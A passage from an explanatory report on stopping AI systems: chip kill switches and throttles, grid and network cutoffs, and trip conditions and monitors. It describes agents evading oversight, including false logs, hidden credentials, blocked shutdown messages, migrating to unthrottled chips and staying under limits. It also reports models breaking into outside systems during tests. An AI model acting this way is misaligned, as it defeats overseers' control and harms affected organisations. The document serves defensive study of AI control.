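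Forzani wrote the module's circuits in a hardware description language and verified them on two small processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and switched the chip on and off correctly. These tests show that the logic works, but not how it would perform in a large commercial chip or under physical attack. A single module also lacks the protection that Petrie's design gets from having thousands of blocks. The module stores a secret key, and an attacker who extracted it could forge messages for any chip that shared that key.

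Delivering the message to the chip is the harder problem. An agent that controls the machine's software can't alter the module, but it might recognize the message and keep it from reaching the chip. An operator could also block it by disconnecting the network. Forzani tried to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences by encoding its bytes in the numbers that a language model uses to represent each sentence's meaning. But software could detect the sentences because they were statistically unusual, and decoding them looked different from the chip's normal work.

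Decoding the sentences also requires running a language model. The disguised version therefore has a learned component between the monitor and the switch, even though the switch itself is designed. An agent that could interfere with that model might prevent a shutdown without touching the module.

The module therefore passes the alteration test only if the system it stops can't block the message, and it passes the operator test only if the operator can't block it. Whether it passes the judgment test depends on how the monitor decides to send the message. Blocking messages doesn't defeat Petrie's design, because the chip stops when a license is blocked, but Forzani's design can act much sooner when the connection is working.

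### Slowing a chip without stopping it

Stopping a chip also stops other users' work on it, which makes people reluctant to act on an uncertain warning. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing the chip instead, by an amount that could depend on how serious the threat seems.

Researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 chip in software and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. A model first reads the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then writes the answer piece by piece, a phase called decode. The phases use memory differently, so the same restriction can cripple one and barely affect the other.

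Ma and colleagues chose four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's processing cores use. The fourth acts on the "shared memory" inside each core. The table gives the effects of the strongest setting, which leaves one eighth of the resource or makes the delay eight times longer:

| Control | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Time to settle | Added flip-flops |
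|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 57 microseconds | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | No comparable figure | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 3.5 to 5 microseconds | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared memory accesses at once | 63% | 17% | About 3.5 microseconds | 0 |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and 10,000 of them are negligible on a chip this size. The settling times range from 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles at 1,410 megahertz. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times too long. The smaller cache takes the longest to settle because data already in the closed part stays usable until new data replaces it.

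Losing 80% of performance means work takes five times as long, but no single control slows both phases that much. Suppose a task normally spends 20% of its time in prefill and 80% in decode. Ignoring the small side effects, shrinking the cache would make the task take 1.8 times as long, and lengthening the delay would make it take 4.2 times as long. Using both would make it take about five times as long if the two did not interact. But most pairs of controls overlap, so using them together has less effect than their separate effects would suggest.

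The best control also depends on how many requests the chip handles together. A longer delay works best on small batches, and the other three controls work best on large ones. The change happens somewhere between 512 and 1,024 requests. Whoever ran the throttle would have to know roughly what the chip was doing or apply several controls at once.

The simulations suggest that throttling could have little effect on most other work. Ma and colleagues also ran six programs that were not language models, such as graphics and scientific calculations. The L2 controls slowed them far less than they slowed the AI workload. The shared memory control also slowed them far less, except for one physics program that uses that memory heavily. But disabling processing cores slowed nearly everything.

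False alarms are less disruptive when the chip throttles the system instead of shutting it down, so operators have less reason to disable the throttle. But a throttled system can still send a password or copy a file. Throttling gives people time to investigate, and they may still need another cutoff to stop the system completely.

An AI model could detect that it had slowed down and try to rewrite its software. Ma and colleagues expect this to recover little performance, because the programs they tested already adapt to the memory available. They did not have an AI try it. The model could also switch to a smaller, weaker model, which they count as a success because it reduces what the system can do.

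The controls have no software interface, which helps them on the alteration test. But Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can change the chip's hardware, even with physical access, so their study does not show how well the controls would resist a determined owner. Whether the controls pass the judgment and operator tests depends on what triggers them. Ma and colleagues suggest either a classifier on the chip, which would be a learned component, or a signed order from a trusted authority, but they leave the choice to others.

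### Old chips, late licenses and extra chips

A manufacturer that decided today to add a cutoff would still have to design it, produce the chips and wait for them to replace older ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work began in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

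Even then, the old chips would remain. Petrie cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every chip made from now on had a cutoff, chips without one would provide only 10% of the total after 33 months. This would severely limit anyone training a frontier model on the older chips. But a self-funding agent doesn't need a tenth of the world's computing power, and it might find older chips cheaper to rent.

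*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments find and record existing stocks of AI chips. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead. The chips would then stay in places where someone could cut them off by other means. Built-in cutoffs seem most useful as an addition to such measures, at least for the next several years.

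Licenses also take time to stop a chip. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. If copies of an AI system doubled every 3.5 days, as in the earlier illustration, an authorizer that stopped renewing week-long licenses could still face four times as many copies by the time the old licenses ran out. Knight Capital's faulty software did all its damage in 45 minutes, so even a daily license could have expired too late.

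Shorter licenses would stop a chip sooner but make every data center more dependent on the authorizer. With hourly licenses, an outage of little more than an hour could stop all the chips. Power cuts are a problem for licenses of any length, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. A data center that lost both its power and its network connection would need another way to get new licenses. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the data on storage devices. A designer could combine licensing with throttling, requiring a short license for full speed and a longer one for running at all.

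Throttling acts quickly, but a system can offset it by using more chips. If each chip runs at 20% of normal speed, the system needs five to do the work of one. A self-funding agent might not be able to afford the extra chips. In the earlier example, its running cost would rise from $168 a week to $840, while its income is only $200.

Slowing the chips could also make a population of copies shrink. Suppose throttling cut the rate at which each copy started new ones from 0.5 a day to 0.1, while people kept stopping copies at a rate of 0.3 a day. The population would then halve about every 3.5 days instead of doubling. But this works only if the throttle reaches nearly all the copies. Copies on chips without the throttle would keep multiplying at the old rate, and an agent that could rent such a chip would have a strong reason to move to it. An agent on hijacked machines would not pay the higher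 bill.

### What companies and lawmakers did in 2026

No production AI chip has any of these cutoffs. Sharma notes in *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column, that there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it remotely disabled chips in use over an export violation.

The product closest to a built-in cutoff is Nvidia's Sentry, announced in September 2026. It runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles data traffic. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the BlueField-4 in Nvidia's reference design sits on the path between an agent and its AI model. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to leave its permitted software environment. Nvidia (2026) says this takes milliseconds.

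Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says Sentry is meant to keep working even if an agent takes over the main computer. That is a serious attempt to meet the alteration test, although Sentry is itself software and its security depends on how well it stays isolated from that computer. Sentry can follow fixed rules, but it can also use AI models to detect unusual behavior, in which case it relies on learned judgment. It fails the operator test because the operator sets the rules. It also can't stop an agent that has moved to hardware without Sentry.

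Nvidia has gone further with tracking. The company said on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It could help an authorizer decide which chips to license, but it does not stop any from running.

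Congress is also focusing on location. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It passed a committee vote in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. The act was not yet law.

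In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version that does not require a cutoff. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says that nothing in the measure directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not ban such mechanisms, but it does not order chips to stop working outside approved locations either. *The Closing Window*, by contrast, suggests that governments require chips to prove where they are in order to function. The June version also rules out requiring physical changes to chips for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Eastland reports that the final bill changed little. If these provisions survived, the law would not require a cutoff in any chip.

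## Can a data center be cut off from power or the network?

No AI chip in use has a built-in cutoff, so stopping one requires cutting off its power, its network connections or the account that rents it. Engineers build data centers to keep running when the grid fails, so if a utility disconnected one, its generators would probably start.

### What keeps a data center running

Even a brief dip in voltage can crash a computer, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and their machines. The UPS switches the machines to batteries as soon as it detects a disturbance. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that some sites use central units of 2 to 5 megawatts and others put a unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. The batteries only have to last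 until the grid recovers or a backup generator starts. Some sites instead use a flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

On 10 July 2024, a faulty power line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Nearby data centers then took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid, although the utility had not disconnected any of them. Many sites switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

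A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, says that about 3,800 megawatts of data centers in Virginia switched to backup power after a line failed. The timeline in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that 2,970 megawatts had left the grid within 24 seconds. This pushed up the grid's voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts left about a minute later. PJM's total is slightly less than the sum of the two drops. The sites returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

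Nobody was trying to shut these data centers down, but the events show how little a site depends on the grid from minute to minute. Sites can also run on backup power for much longer. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that after a 2025 fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, the data centers served by that substation used backup power for several days. PJM thinks data centers disconnect from the grid too readily, and it expects national standards in 2027 to set minimum requirements for staying connected during brief faults. Such rules would reduce accidental switching to backup power but leave the backup equipment in place.

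Backup power sometimes fails. When a company trains a model, thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that these swings are wearing out batteries and generators early. Cutting the grid supply might therefore stop some AI data centers, but it would not be reliable in an emergency.

Other sites hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites one firm's count of 12 projects that would get most of their power from on-site plants, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Another firm counts 59 data centers, with about 90 gigawatts, that plan to build at least some of their own supply. Much of this capacity may never be built, and some off-grid sites have had serious outages. But when an off-grid site is running, the utility has no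 breaker to open. A gas supplier could close a valve, though one off-grid data center in Virginia switched to diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

Cutting off many large sites at once could also damage the grid. Power stations can't reduce their output instantly, so a sudden fall in demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. PJM lost just under 4% of its demand in the July 2026 event and regained control of the imbalance within nine minutes. The operator of the smaller Texas grid estimates that losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once would put the system at risk of failure, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). Disconnecting three one-gigawatt data centers together would exceed that limit, so officials would have to disconnect them in stages, which would give an agent running at all three a warning.

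### The emergency power-off button

A button inside the building can cut the power between the batteries and the machines, which the utility can't do. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) describes a common design, in which a push button at each main exit opens a heavy-duty switch or trips the circuit breakers, cutting power to the room's computers and cooling. This is meant to protect firefighters, who might otherwise spray water on equipment that the batteries are still powering.

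Authorized staff and emergency responders must both be able to reach the button. Pressing it gives the machines no time to save their work, so it can destroy or corrupt data and interrupt every service in the room. Installers often add a breakaway lock to prevent accidental presses.

Many American data centers don't need an emergency power-off button. Section 645.10 of the National Electrical Code requires a way to disconnect the power, but EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) says this applies only to rooms that use the code's more relaxed wiring rules for computer equipment. Owners who follow the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out. *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a post by jar546, who enforced the rule for years, says the 2026 draft keeps this choice. Many owners would be glad to leave the button out. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC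 645 Might Not be for You* says that IT managers dread the buttons because a single press can bring down a whole network.

Even a room that uses the relaxed rules can omit the buttons if it houses a "critical operations data system". The code defines this as equipment that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Business continuity could cover almost any commercial data center. To omit the buttons, the owner must have an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff available at all times to guide responders, and fire protection measures.

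A separate fire standard, NFPA 75, requires power to electronic equipment to shut off automatically when a fire suppression system floods the room with gas, unless a risk assessment has found that the power needs to stay on. Some data centers therefore already have a cutoff with no learned component, although it responds only to fire.

A hardwired button passes the alteration test, since software can't hold a relay closed once someone has cut its circuit. It also passes the judgment test, because a person decides when to press it. But it fails the operator test, because the owner can disconnect it or choose not to install it. The fire service, however, can enter a building and cut the power even if the owner objects, which is unusual for an outside authority.

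A 2021 fire at a data center belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud shows how much preparation matters. The building had no general electrical cutoff, and its diesel generators were set to start automatically. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* summarizes an official investigation, which found that the utility cut the supply at 1:30 a.m. but that the burning building still had power at 2:14. The fire service's report, quoted on the NANOG mailing list, instead puts the utility's disconnection at 3:28, but it also notes that the inverters, part of the backup system, were still live then.

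The second fire began on 1 March 2026, when objects struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said the fire department shut off both the facility's power and its generators, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. An outside authority controlled both the shutdown and the restart, much as the IEC's rule on resets would require.

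However, Amazon had no evident reason to resist, and everyone could see the danger. In an AI emergency, the building might look normal. Firefighters would have no reason to be there, and the operator might insist that nothing was wrong.

### Six steps to a blackout

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, examine whether US officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. They conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could do so quickly within the law. Cutting power is the last of six steps in their ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

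| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or access keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
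| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

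Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. For example, the hardware may be hard to find, or on-site backup power may keep it running, as happened in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connections. Other failures could come from legal and institutional uncertainty. They therefore call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best, and see a court order as the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily.

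Their main example is an agent that a medium-sized firm builds for commercial cyber operations. The firm licenses a frontier model with unpublished weights, trains it further and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees.

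The first three steps fail. Monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent sends false logs to its own firm. Nobody has a complete list of its credentials to revoke. The model's developer can't shut it down because the license gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware. The data center's operator can still cut off the right machines, but it may not know anything is wrong if the customer pays on time.

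Colgan and colleagues point out that such failures could share a cause. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or break into the computers that would carry it out. Suppose each of the first five steps had a 50% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail in one case in 32. If a single deception could defeat them all, they might fail together in nearly half of cases. Adding more steps improves safety little if they all rely on the same falsified logs.

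### Cutting the network or the account

Cutting the network does less damage than cutting the power because the machines keep their data, which investigators may need. An isolated agent can no longer send orders, spend money or copy itself to other sites. It could still interfere with equipment inside the building, so isolation mainly gives people time to decide whether to switch it off.

It also makes sense to cut the network before the power, or at the same moment. If someone cut the grid supply first, an agent that noticed the switch to backup power might have several minutes or several days to send out model weights, depending on whether the generators started. At 10 gigabits per second, sending 100 gigabytes of weights would take 80 seconds.

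The operator can isolate a customer fairly easily by disabling the connections to that customer's machines. An outsider has a harder job, because a large data center may have links to many carriers. If a building had 12 links and officials had a 95% chance of blocking each one in time, they would have only a 54% chance of blocking all 12. This puts officials in the position of the attacker in Petrie's chip design, who must defeat every security block. Neon's developer had the same problem on a single Mac, when the agent sent its traffic through another server.

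Suspending a cloud account is more precise and needs no access to the building. A cloud company can stop the rented machines and refuse to start new ones, even if the customer objects. In the Brown scenario, suspending only the credentials that investigators knew about would leave the others working. If the firm rented its machines from a cloud company, suspending its entire account would disable all the credentials under it, but would also stop the firm's legitimate work. Neither measure would remove the agent's access to the hundreds of organizations it had already entered. It might continue from one of their computers, or move to a seller that doesn't require an account.

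### Finding the right machines

All these measures require someone to know where the system is running. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

Electricity use is a poor guide to where an agent is running. The two H100 chips that ran the larger model in Palisade's experiment draw up to about 1.4 kilowatts together. The data centers in Loudoun County can draw about 4,248 megawatts, according to Wharton's slides, or roughly three million times as much. The agent's use would be too small to notice on the utility's meters, and blacking out all the county's data centers to stop it would be far out of proportion.

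NERC's draft rules would make the owners and operators of large computing sites register if the site could draw at least 50 megawatts and had a high-voltage connection. This would give officials a list of places where someone might train a frontier model. It wouldn't help them find two chips in an office building or identify which customer at a registered site was running the agent. For that, they would need records from cloud companies and network carriers, preferably ones the agent couldn't falsify.

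### Copies, published weights and dependent services

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists detection, distributed systems and human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Axios similarly says that today's strongest AI systems run across many computers and cannot be shut off by pulling a single plug.

Cutting off one data center may not stop an AI system, partly because companies often run the same service in several places, so that if one site fails, another takes over. An AI service set up this way could survive the loss of a building without trying to escape. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could use the same methods.

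Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. For other agents, detection, decision and shutdown must together take less time than the agent needs to move. Neon had a usable copy running within an hour of its developer's second email. OpenAI's procedure gives its staff 30 minutes to judge an alarm, so they might stop a move that fast if the alarm came immediately. In the Brown scenario, the agent is active for weeks before anyone notices, so a faster breaker would make no difference.

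If a model's weights have been published, cutting off the data center stops the running copy, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can start another elsewhere. If the agent kept its memory, access keys and wallet only on the stopped machines, though, the new copy would start without its plans or money. The shutdown could have a more lasting effect if the weights were unpublished and nobody had already copied them.

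People may be reluctant to stop an AI system that other services depend on. The Indian Express (2026) reports a concern that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life, because power grids, financial systems and other critical infrastructure are so interconnected. In a colocation building, cutting the power would also affect unrelated customers. The electrical code reflects the same conflict, since the facilities that can most easily avoid having an emergency shutoff button include those most important to public safety. An operator could limit the disruption if, before any emergency, it put critical services on separate circuits and tested whether they can run without the AI.

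Researchers have begun to consider what to do when cutting off any single facility would not stop an AI. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by RAND, a US research organization. They distinguish it from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, in which the authorities can order an owner to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Preparing for the impossible cases means limiting in advance what an AI could attack.

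In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer explores three technical strategies against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the internet worldwide, and the third is using specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. The analysis is preliminary, but the first two options suggest how much harm a late response could do, because they would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response.

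### When a facility cutoff would work

The best case for a facility cutoff is a large training run. It needs thousands of closely connected chips, so it can't easily continue somewhere else, and its location is hard to hide. The worst case is a small agent with copies in unknown places:

| Situation | Would a facility cutoff stop the system? |
|---|---|
| A large training run at a known site, with a cooperative operator | Yes, almost at once, though unsaved work would be lost |
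| An agent on known leased machines, with no copies elsewhere | Yes, if the data center's operator agrees to disconnect them |
| The same agent, with an operator who refuses | Only after officials gain entry or force the operator to act; cutting the grid supply alone would probably fail |
| A site with its own power plant and an operator who refuses | Only if officials can reach the on-site plant and any backup generators, or the machines themselves |
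| An agent with copies at several known sites | Only if every site acts before a standby copy can take over |
| A small agent at an unknown location | No |
| A model with published weights | It would stop one running copy, but not the model's use elsewhere |

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cutoff when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. In a greater emergency, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They would still have to shut off the generators, which the OVHcloud fire suggests could take hours at a site that hadn't prepared for it.

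## What should set off a cutoff?

A breaker can cut the power in a fraction of a second, but it needs a trigger. An AI system that is causing harm mostly does the same things as one doing its job, such as opening connections, renting servers, spending money and running code. Telling the two apart usually takes judgment, and the best detectors that are fast enough are other AI models. A cutoff with a very simple actuator may therefore still depend on a learned component. Ma and colleagues, who designed the throttling controls for chips, treat detection as a separate research problem. They require only that the path from the trigger to the throttle be as well protected as the throttle itself.

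A cutoff's trip condition is the measured event or threshold that sets it off. In a chemical plant, it might be a pressure of 12 bar in a tank that bursts at 20. Nobody has a figure like that for AI agents. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cases in which a model had broken into outside systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as bad. If those signs had been the trip condition, they would have caused more than two million stops for each serious incident. Anthropic made the first pass broad on purpose, so a stricter rule would cause fewer needless stops, but it could also miss more incidents.

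### What a late trip costs

Models from four AI companies broke into real outside systems during security tests that came to light in 2026:

| Company | Time before the company noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | Staff stopped the tests after a security alert |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Up to three or four months (April to 24 July) | One model stopped by itself; the other runs ended without intervention |
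| Anthropic, a fourth incident | About seven months (January to August) | The run ended without intervention |
| Google, three incidents | Two to three months (May to late July) | The model stopped by itself |
| Meta | Not public as of August | Not public as of August |

The OpenAI figure is the time from the day the agents reached the internet to the day of the alert, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found its first three cases by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything either.

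Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests for several AI developers, told the developers involved about the incidents in late July. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped timeline from the first unauthorized action to containment.

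Counting on a model to stop by itself would be unwise. When Anthropic reran its model from different points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

None of these models was spreading copies of itself. If copies doubled every 3.5 days, as in the earlier illustration, a delay of d days would multiply their number by 2^(d/3.5):

| Delay | Increase in the number of copies |
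|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2 times |
| 7 days | 4 times |
| 11 days (as at OpenAI) | 9 times |
| 15 days | About 20 times |

Fifteen days is also a legal deadline for reporting some AI incidents. In that time, ten copies would grow to about 195, and by the end they would be adding about 40 a day. Investigators who could stop only 30 a day would have fallen behind.

### Limits that need no learned part

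Fixed limits are quick and predictable, and an engineer can test them in advance. Each has a gap that a resource loop could grow through:

| Trip condition | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a resource loop could stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Runaway buying, as at Knight Capital | Harm that costs little, or that uses hijacked computers | Split spending among accounts or pay from an unknown wallet |
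| Limit on chips or copies | A large training run, or many copies under one account | A single small agent | Keep a few copies with each of many sellers |
| Time limit | An agent that people have forgotten about | Anything that happens before time runs out | Start a successor with a new clock |
| Missed check-in | An agent whose operator is dead, absent or locked out | An agent whose operator keeps approving it | Imitate or persuade the person who checks in |

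A cap on total spending also limits the number of copies. If each copy costs $168 a week to run, a weekly cap of $1,680 allows no more than ten. But this works only if someone can add up the spending across all of an agent's accounts. If each account had its own cap of $1,680, an agent with 20 accounts could run 200 copies. A cap low enough to stop the smallest agents would also stop nearly every ordinary customer. Neon's wallet, for example, held only about $5.52.

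A limit on growth rate needs a limit on total size as well. Suppose a cloud company cut off any customer whose use rose by more than 50% in a week. An agent whose use grew by 40% a week would never be cut off, and after 12 weeks its use would be about 57 times as high.

An eight-hour time limit would have ended every run in the Anthropic incidents early, since each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the limit might still have come too late to prevent some of the damage. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour before the library's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. A shorter limit would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, since companies increasingly use agents for tasks that take many hours.

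Triggering the cutoff on a missed check-in suits the situation Neon's developer staged, in which the owner had apparently died. If Neon had needed a person's confirmation every day, it would have stopped within a day of the last one. The confirmation would have to come through something Neon couldn't imitate, such as a physical key. The requirement would also have to apply to Neon's standby copy, which was set to start when the Mac stopped responding.

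Fixed limits work best when the operator knows exactly what the system should be doing. A sealed test has no reason to contact the internet, so a single outside connection could trigger the cutoff. That rule would probably have stopped the Anthropic incidents at the start, because the tests had an open internet connection that nobody intended. But the people writing the rule have to agree on what is allowed. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and some tests of this kind normally use the internet.

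The OpenAI case would have been harder to catch with such a rule. Its agents sent their requests through Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages and was allowed to use the internet. A rule that monitored only the agents' own machines would have recorded ordinary traffic to an approved service. Limiting where Artifactory itself could connect might have worked, but only if someone had anticipated the need.

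### Holtman's three interlocks

An ideal trip condition for a resource loop would measure the agent's growing power directly, whatever form it took. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, includes one among three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. The agent stops if:

stop button pressed, or t > T_max, or U_p > U_max

The button lets people stop the agent when they see it doing something unwanted. The time limit stops it after T_max steps, in case people can no longer press the button. The power limit is for an agent that improves too quickly for people to press the button in time. Once any of the three is triggered, the agent takes no further action.

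U_p measures the agent's ability to achieve its goals. It is the total reward the agent expects from the best plan it can find, with later rewards counting for less:

U_p = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the reward in the first period, R₁ in the next, and so on, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Suppose the reward is weekly income in dollars and γ is 0.9. An agent that expects to earn $200 every week has a U_p of 200/(1 − 0.9) = 2,000. Suppose it then finds a plan that would still earn $200 a week for five weeks but $2,000 a week from then on. Its U_p rises to about 12,600. If U_max is 10,000, the agent stops as soon as it finds the plan, before it has earned or spent an extra dollar. A spending cap would have no extra spending to detect for at least five weeks.

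Holtman's measure also doesn't depend on where the power comes from. Better reasoning, more money and more chips all raise U_p if they help the agent achieve its goals.

To remove the direct incentive to resist, Holtman has the agent plan in an imaginary world where the interlocks have no effect. In that world, the agent keeps working after someone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. The agent can still have an indirect reason to interfere. In Holtman's example, an agent plans to threaten people into making paperclips and expects its threats to work better if it first blocks their access to the button.

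The power limit would stop such a plan only if the agent rated it highly enough. In the example above, suppose the threats would be worth 50,000 if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. With a 90% chance of success, the plan is worth 45,000 and trips the limit. With a 15% chance, it is worth 7,500, which is below the limit of 10,000 but more than the honest plan's 2,000, so the agent would go ahead with it.

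These interlocks are part of the agent's own design, not separate hardware. Holtman acknowledges that the agent could damage them while pursuing something else, through a mistaken prediction, or through a random action taken to learn. The power limit also fails the judgment test, because the agent calculates U_p with a learned model of the world. If that model underestimates what a plan would achieve, the limit doesn't trip. Holtman therefore wants any potentially powerful agent to have several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight.

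Another, more practical obstacle is that agents built on language models, such as Neon, do not normally calculate a number like U_p that an engineer could connect to a switch, so people have to estimate their power from outside.

### How reliable are learned monitors?

Trip conditions that use a learned part can respond to the meaning of what a system does, which fixed limits can't:

| Trip condition | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a resource loop could stay under it |
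|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that checks actions | Familiar kinds of attack or fraud | New methods, or a harmful job split into harmless-looking steps | Earn money through work that looks ordinary |
| Monitor of written reasoning or internal activity | Harmful plans that appear there | Plans that it can't read or that it misinterprets | Treat expansion as a normal part of the task |
| Capability test | A model that can already hack, copy itself or support itself | Abilities that the system gains after the test | Improve its tools and instructions later |

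Capability tests come closest to measuring power, but they usually take place before release. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that tools and services can change what a system can do without changing the model's weights, so testers should include the ones it will have in use. This is difficult with a self-funding agent because it can buy tools and services that the testers never considered. Behavioral tests also have gaps. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that in its four incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

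Monitors that watch a system at work did better when Anthropic tested them on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that check actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. The results are good, but Anthropic ran the tests already knowing what had happened.

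A monitor that reads transcripts afterward missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model kept insisting in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as unreal. A fixed rule against uploading software from a sealed test would have applied regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, so the case also shows that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor without any deliberate deception.

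Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read a model's internal activity.

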